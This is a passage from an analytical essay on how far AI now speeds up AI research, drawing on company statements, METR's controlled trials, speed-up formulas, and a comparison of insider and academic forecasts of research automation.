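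On 29 November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in both the quality of recent models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He meant AI that helps researchers with work such as designing models, generating training data and debugging, and he did not claim that the process runs without people.

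The two statements are compatible if AI's help has kept progress at its old rate. As good ideas become scarcer, a company might need more and more help to stay on the same trend. AI could then be a major factor in every new model without the index accelerating.

Timing explains less. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the report appeared with the first of them. Kavukcuoglu may have had the later ones in mind, but five weeks is a short time for a large laboratory to change how it works. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of faster research, because the four models differ in how they trade speed against depth, and one round of research can produce several such variants.

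The report and Kavukcuoglu's remark are in some tension over Argon. The report attributes Argon's high score to money and machines, while his remark covers a series of models that includes Argon. The report is the better evidence about pace because it relies on a measured trend, and the interview contains no comparable number. However, the report may soon be out of date. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* says that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next generations of Gemini.

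Google DeepMind's 88% doesn't show that it has automated less than Anthropic, because Anthropic reports who wrote the code and Google DeepMind reports whether a person was involved. If an engineer asks an agent for a change, corrects its plan and approves the result, Anthropic's measure would count the change as AI-written and Google DeepMind's would count it as human-steered. The companies' capability indices also use different tests, which may explain part of the gap in pace.

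### Why research speeds up less than coding

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

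According to the essay, as reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges. It succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

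Anthropic warns that eight times as much code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Coding is also only part of a research project.

Suppose that a project takes 20 days, half of them spent on coding. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes one day instead of ten. The other ten days remain, the project takes 11 days, and the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast as before. In general, if a share p of the time becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole project is

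S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | That part becomes twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Even instant coding could only double the speed of this project. Further gains have to come from parts of the job that AI has not yet sped up, such as research taste.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work, but faster coding also changes what they try. 新智元 reports that one researcher told METR that some ideas used to take a day or two to code and run, and that AI's help had made more of them worth testing. Another researcher hands ten ideas at once to agents. Such researchers may gain more than the hours saved suggest. But the extra ideas are presumably ones they would once have rejected as less promising, and testing them takes computing power.

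### Controlled studies of the speed-up

METR's coding trials can show how fast the same developers would have worked without AI, which company figures can't. Experienced open-source developers bring tasks from their own projects, and each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In February, METR (2026) published results for tools from late 2025 alongside those from its first trial.

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
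|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Some of the same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both later intervals include no effect. But the trial probably missed the largest gains, since the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI are likely to drop out of a study that sometimes forbids it. METR thinks the true speed-up among those developers and tasks could be much higher.

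METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published on 30 November 2026, compared two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.6. METR randomly assigned each participant one of the models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, so the study did not measure the gain over no AI, which would be larger. The task had a single number to improve, so the result may not hold for less clear-cut research.

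### What a doubling of progress would require

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double the pace of progress on its own. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally account for a share w of progress and become g times as fast to improve, the overall pace becomes

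P = w × g + (1 − w)

With w between a half and two thirds, a doubling requires g to be 2.5 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of g. Cotra allows g to be as low as 2, so the required speed-up is 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find, so after months of fast progress the required speed-up might be about 10. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

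Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which fits the calculation well but is weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time. Such a speed-up would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as coding. Under the formula for S, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to help with at least 90% of a researcher's time.

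The project with ten times faster coding shows how large the gap is, since a labour speed-up of 1.8 would raise the overall pace by only about 20% under Cotra's assumptions. Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers far more than the trials have measured, or it causes less of the acceleration than METR guessed. AI could be helping them more, since they use unreleased models and far more computing power than the open-source developers had. A smaller role for AI would require only modest changes to METR's figures. If progress were 1.4 times as fast as before and AI had caused half of the increase, a labour speed-up of 1.7 to 2 would account for AI's share. The public evidence fits this smaller effect better, but METR made its higher estimate after seeing unpublished data.

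### Levels of automation reached so far

The parts of the job are now at very different levels on Epoch AI's scale, where level 5 is full autonomy. The levels in this table are rough estimates from the published evidence.

| Part of the job | What AI does at the leading companies | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Writes most of it, usually while a person steers or reviews | 3 to 4 |
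| Making code faster against a clear measure | Finds very large improvements from a general request | 4 |
| Running experiments | Writes the code, watches the runs and takes extra measurements | 3 to 4 |
| Choosing ideas and judging results | Offers suggestions, while people decide | 2 |

Level 5 is rare even in coding. About 12% of Google DeepMind's code changes needed no human to steer or contribute, and these may be mostly routine. None of the evidence shows a company developing a new model without researchers, which Clark's forecast requires.

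METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Those parts matter more for full automation than the share of code that AI writes. Some Anthropic researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" in this work and that such contributions could come soon.

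## Whose judgement deserves more weight

Company insiders see evidence that conference authors don't, but they also have a stake in the answer, and many joined their companies because they already expected rapid progress. Conference authors are more independent, but few of them had thought hard about the question, and nobody had tested their skill at forecasting. Inside knowledge is more useful for a forecast about 2028 than for one about 2047, so the weight each group deserves depends on the question.

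### What each group can see

Insiders use new models months before anyone else, and they can check how often those models finish real research tasks. This private evidence seems to support early dates for automating AI research. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff attributed more of the company's faster progress to AI than the published data alone would support.

But insiders' knowledge advantage doesn't last long. Companies eventually release most of their models, so outsiders in 2026 know much of what insiders knew in 2024. If private information explained most of the disagreement, outsiders should by now have moved close to the dates insiders gave two years ago. Some did, such as the AI Futures Project. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave only a 25% chance that AI would outperform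 leading professionals in every non-physical occupation by 2039, even assuming this happens before 2100. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from how people interpret evidence that both sides can see.

Conference authors have a broader view, because they include people who work on robots, medical images and pure theory. This breadth is more useful for a question about every human task than for one about AI research. Their work may also differ from the work that companies are trying to automate. A doctoral student with a few processors faces different problems from a team running a training job on thousands, and the surveys' term "AI researcher" covers both.

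Insiders can also misjudge what they see. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as fast, a much larger speedup than any controlled trial has found. Insiders are better placed to judge what a model can do, but apparently not how much time it saves.

### What each group stands to gain

A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which means managing investors' expectations. This gives them a reason to announce bold goals, so OpenAI's date for an automated researcher deserves somewhat less weight.

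Warnings are harder to dismiss as sales talk. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to help develop ways of slowing their own industry, which seems unlikely to attract investors. A sceptic can answer that warning about a product's dangerous power also advertises that power. But Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and company researchers still mostly expected today's methods to be enough to automate AI research. A desire for publicity can't explain anonymous answers. Self-persuasion still could, since people who have given years to a project, and perhaps own shares in it, have personal reasons to believe it will succeed.

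Conference authors also answered anonymously, so fear of ridicule shouldn't have affected what they wrote, though it may have affected what they had thought about beforehand. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that a university group could lose its funding over such talk. Professional pride could also lead researchers to give later dates, but the surveys of other workers gave only weak evidence that people generally think their own job is unusually safe.

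The surveys did not reward accuracy. In 2023 respondents got $50 for finishing a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, however carelessly they answered. People who have thought more about the subject do seem to hold different views. Grace and colleagues found that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. They note that worried people may just think about it more. They published no such comparison for predicted dates.

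### How people come to be in each group

Believers tend to join the leading companies, as several of Field and colleagues' interviewees said. A 2018 survey gives some idea of how large such a selection effect can be. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) compared people at two mainstream AI conferences with people at a conference devoted to human-level AI. Those at the specialist conference gave earlier dates, even after allowing for job, region and gender. For the four most demanding milestones, the study's coefficients imply waits about half as long. The specialists were also more certain, with about half as many years between their 10% and 90% dates.

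Nothing suggests that the people at the specialist conference had seen secret models. They had chosen a conference on a subject they presumably thought was important, and that choice alone was associated with a twofold difference in the predicted wait. Halving the 24-year wait in the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast would move it from 2050 to 2038. A selection effect of that size couldn't by itself produce a forecast of 2027 or 2028, although choosing an employer may select more strongly than choosing a conference.

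If a company mostly hires people who expect early automation, most of its staff will expect it whether or not they are right, so the number who do is weak evidence. This selection doesn't make them wrong, because someone may have joined the company after reading the evidence correctly.

Researchers were invited to the surveys because they had published a conference paper, which has little to do with their views on timelines. Those who chose to answer could still differ from those who didn't. Three survey teams checked for this by looking up public information about people who hadn't responded.

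| Survey | How respondents differed from non-respondents |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Fewer citations (2,741 on average, against 4,528) and less time in the field (8.6 years, against 11.1) |
| 2019 | Lower h-index (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it), and more likely to work in a university |
| 2023 | People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, women 66%, people in Asia 84% |

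The surveys therefore underrepresent prominent researchers and people in industry. The shortage of prominent researchers probably matters little, because in both 2016 and 2023 Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

The underrepresentation of industry staff among respondents would matter only if their views were very different from everyone else's. Suppose 30% of the people invited work in industry. At 61% of the average response rate, they make up about 18% of respondents, 12 points below their share of invitations. If industry staff put the probability of an event 10 points higher than everyone else did, correcting for this would raise the average by only about one point.

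A more serious gap is that the surveys miss people whose employers keep all their work secret. These people publish nothing at conferences, so they are never invited, yet they are the most likely to have used unreleased models. Checks on non-response can't detect their absence because those checks cover only people on the mailing list.

### Industry and university researchers compared

The public data don't show a clear difference between industry and university researchers on timelines. Grace and colleagues checked demographic factors, including sector, for 2023 and report that most had minimal influence on views about HLMI, but they don't give separate dates for each sector. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that a respondent's type of job mostly made no significant difference.

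The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result in 2025, the year its panel began. It compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time, on every question where one answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. If the groups didn't differ, chance would produce about 20, so any real differences are probably few or small.

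However, "industry" is much broader than the leading AI companies. Of the panel's 76 industry members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 had given earlier dates than the other 56, the median for the whole group would still have been later than about a third of the other 56 answers. With so few people from the leading companies, the panel's results might not show a sizeable gap between them and everyone else.

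Field and colleagues did find such a gap, but their sample was small and not random. The evidence fits a divide between a few companies and the rest of the field better than one between industry and universities. It would also fit a divide between company leaders and everyone else, including less vocal staff at the same companies.

Region had a much clearer effect than sector. In 2016 Grace and colleagues found that people with first degrees from Asia put HLMI 30 years away in aggregate, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in 2019 Asian-educated researchers predicted waits 49% shorter than North American-educated ones did. By 2023 their forecast was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined.

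In 2016, the dates given by respondents who had gone to university in different places differed by 44 years, while experience and citations made no significant difference. Since where people studied has no bearing on when machines will be able to do research, this suggests the dates depended heavily on background attitudes and only slightly on anything respondents had learned as researchers. That is a good reason to give these dates less weight.

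Local attitudes may shape insiders' views too. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies care about applications and that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. If that's right, working at an AI company isn't enough to make someone expect one, and some of the confidence among American insiders may come from attitudes in Silicon Valley rather than from the models. But this is one person's impression, and it doesn't fit well with the early dates that Asian-educated researchers gave in the surveys.

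### Skill at forecasting

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 157 experts four questions about the near future, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021. About a quarter of the experts (41) answered at least one question with a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. They failed a very basic test, because hardly anything that uncertain deserves complete confidence.

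Conference authors' forecasts are also unstable. For its 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their aggregate date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small enough for chance to explain the shift, but the date moved later while researchers were coming to expect many individual milestones sooner.

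*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises another doubt, citing a 2014 paper on the historical tendency to place artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly 15 to 25 years in the future. Conference authors in 2023 put HLMI 24 years away, and in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put their own milestone 24 years away. This could be a coincidence, since different people were answering different questions and conference authors had given much longer waits in 2016 and 2022. But one would expect people who have no real way of estimating a date to keep placing it the same number of years away.

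Superforecasters have proven skill, but it hasn't carried over consistently to AI. They predicted AI's performance on the mathematical olympiad less accurately than subject experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents predicted the result of a trial that tested whether language models help people with laboratory biology. The models helped much less than most respondents expected, and superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than those of specialists in virology and biosecurity.

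The two results may have the same cause. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, when superforecasters and experts on its panel disagree, superforecasters predict less progress 86% of the time. Someone who always expects a little less from AI will be more accurate when progress is slow and less accurate when it is fast, without being any better at predicting which will happen. The same caution applies to insiders, whose forecasts will look good whenever progress is fast.

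Superforecasters seem willing to change their minds. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its panel to rate the size of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20, which brought the two groups closer together.

Insiders have too short a track record for us to measure their skill, but their wrong forecasts were off by months or years, while conference authors were off by decades on mathematics. In the AI Digest's survey about 2025, people with early timelines forecast about as well as people with late ones.

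### Research on expert judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Tetlock also found that people who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. This seems to count against insiders, whose forecasts often rest on the single idea that more computing power keeps producing more capable models.

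The best reply is that many insiders do extrapolate, by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Tetlock's result suggests trusting that trend over a professor's hunch, but it doesn't show which trend to extend. Extending the trend for software tasks gives a date of 2027 or 2028, while the slow progress of driverless trucks since 2016 suggests that the last part of a job can take many years to automate. Grace and colleagues add that technology may be easier to predict than politics, since progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular over the long run.

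Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when an expert's intuition can be trusted. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

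No one can meet these conditions when forecasting the full automation of an intellectual occupation, because there are no past cases to practise on. Insiders come closer when they predict what the next model will be able to do. They find out within months whether they were right, and some have now made such predictions for many models in a row. Their intuition about the next two or three models therefore deserves real weight. Conference authors who make predictions about the 2040s have never had feedback on a forecast that far ahead.

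A sceptic can reply that practice at predicting coding and test scores may not help insiders predict progress on the parts of research that remain. If AI improves at choosing research directions in a different way from writing code, insiders' experience could even mislead them, because they have so far watched only the easier kind of progress. This is a serious objection to Clark's forecast, which requires AI to do the whole job, but a much weaker one to a forecast that AI will do most of the work by 2028 while people still choose the direction.

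Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan (2021) address the most closely related subject in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*. They note that experts' technology forecasts have often been inaccurate and badly overconfident, with ranges that too often missed the true value. They propose combining technical experts with people who understand economics, policy and how technologies spread. In their pilot study, forecasters briefed on these subjects gave wider ranges.

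Both conference authors and insiders are mainly technical experts, so both probably give ranges that are too narrow. Insiders can partly defend themselves because an AI company that automates its own research is its own customer, while customers, regulators or suppliers delay many other technologies. Shortages of money or chips, or new laws, could still delay this automation. Amodei and others are now asking for rules that would delay it deliberately, and a forecaster who considers only what the models can do will miss this.

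### What would change each side's mind

A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how eight "experts" and ten superforecasters would respond to the same evidence. Neither group consisted of company insiders. The experts had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine learning research.

METR asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. It measured progress by "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

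Odds make it easier to see how much each group changed its mind. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25, or one to four.

| | Median chance at first | If AI outdoes people on month-long, open-ended research projects | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 |

Superforecasters would change their views a lot in response to the evidence, while experts would hardly change theirs. The experts may have largely expected such systems already, in which case they would learn little from seeing one. Whatever the reason, the two groups would end up almost in agreement.

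The pilot's experts and superforecasters disagreed more about another kind of evidence. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Those superforecasters must either distrust such panels or doubt that replacing researchers would cause that much acceleration. The two groups may also have had different events in mind, since METR found that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split on this.

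METR calls some of the study's averages fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Still, the results suggest that AI success on month-long, open-ended projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration, although both groups would still think a threefold acceleration unlikely. AI hasn't yet shown that success, since OpenAI's agents, working alone, still fail more than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

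### Combining the forecasts

Someone who can't decide between the groups can combine their forecasts. Suppose conference authors give an event a 10% chance and insiders give it 60%. These figures are hypothetical because the two groups have never published forecasts for exactly the same event.

The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives 35%. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds:

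odds = √[(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4)] = √(0.111 × 1.5) ≈ 0.41

Odds of 0.41 correspond to a probability of 0.41 / 1.41, or about 29%. This is lower than 35% because the method gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%, and 10% is further from an even chance than 60% is. The simple average makes more sense if only one group basically understands the situation and nobody knows which. The six-point difference between the methods is small compared with the 50 points between the groups, so the choice of weights matters more than the choice of method.

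A group's record can supply the weights. Suppose that both groups start with equal weight, and that insiders had given ten times as high a probability as conference authors to some past event that then happened, such as 70% against 7%. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the weights changes from 1:1 to 10:1. Insiders now have 10/11 of the weight, and the average becomes

(10/11) × 60% + (1/11) × 10% ≈ 55%

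One success has raised the combined forecast by 20 points, which is a lot to conclude from a single event. The next table shows how the result changes with other records.

| Record | Ratio of weights, insiders to conference authors | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 1:1 | 35% |
| One tenfold success | 10:1 | 55% |
| Three tenfold successes, all independent | 1,000:1 | 60% |
| Three tenfold successes with a single cause | 10:1 | 55% |
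| One tenfold success that counts for half, because the subject was different | 3.2:1 | 48% |
| One tenfold success, and one event that insiders put at 60% and authors at 10% but that didn't happen | 4.4:1 | 51% |

The successes should not be multiplied together as if they were independent, because several that all rest on being right about language models amount to little more than one good judgement. People's errors can be correlated too. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees said their colleagues thought much as they did, so a thousand employees of a few companies supply far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. Conference authors are spread over more institutions and countries, but a shared habit of expecting slow progress would also make their errors correlated.

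Crediting insiders with a tenfold success also overstates their record. Conference authors' forecasts from 2023 implied roughly a 7% chance that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem by 2026, but no insider is on record giving a 70% chance, and OpenAI's own researchers didn't expect their result. Insiders' general expectation of fast progress was closer to the truth, which deserves some weight, but less than a precise forecast would have.

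For a question about AI research in the next two or three years, it seems reasonable to give insiders between two thirds and three quarters of the weight. They know the work and the newest models, and they get quick feedback, but their incentives and the way they joined their companies are reasons not to give them much more. In the example, the combined forecast would then be between 43% and 48%. For a question about the 2040s, insiders' main advantages largely disappear, and equal weights would be easier to defend.
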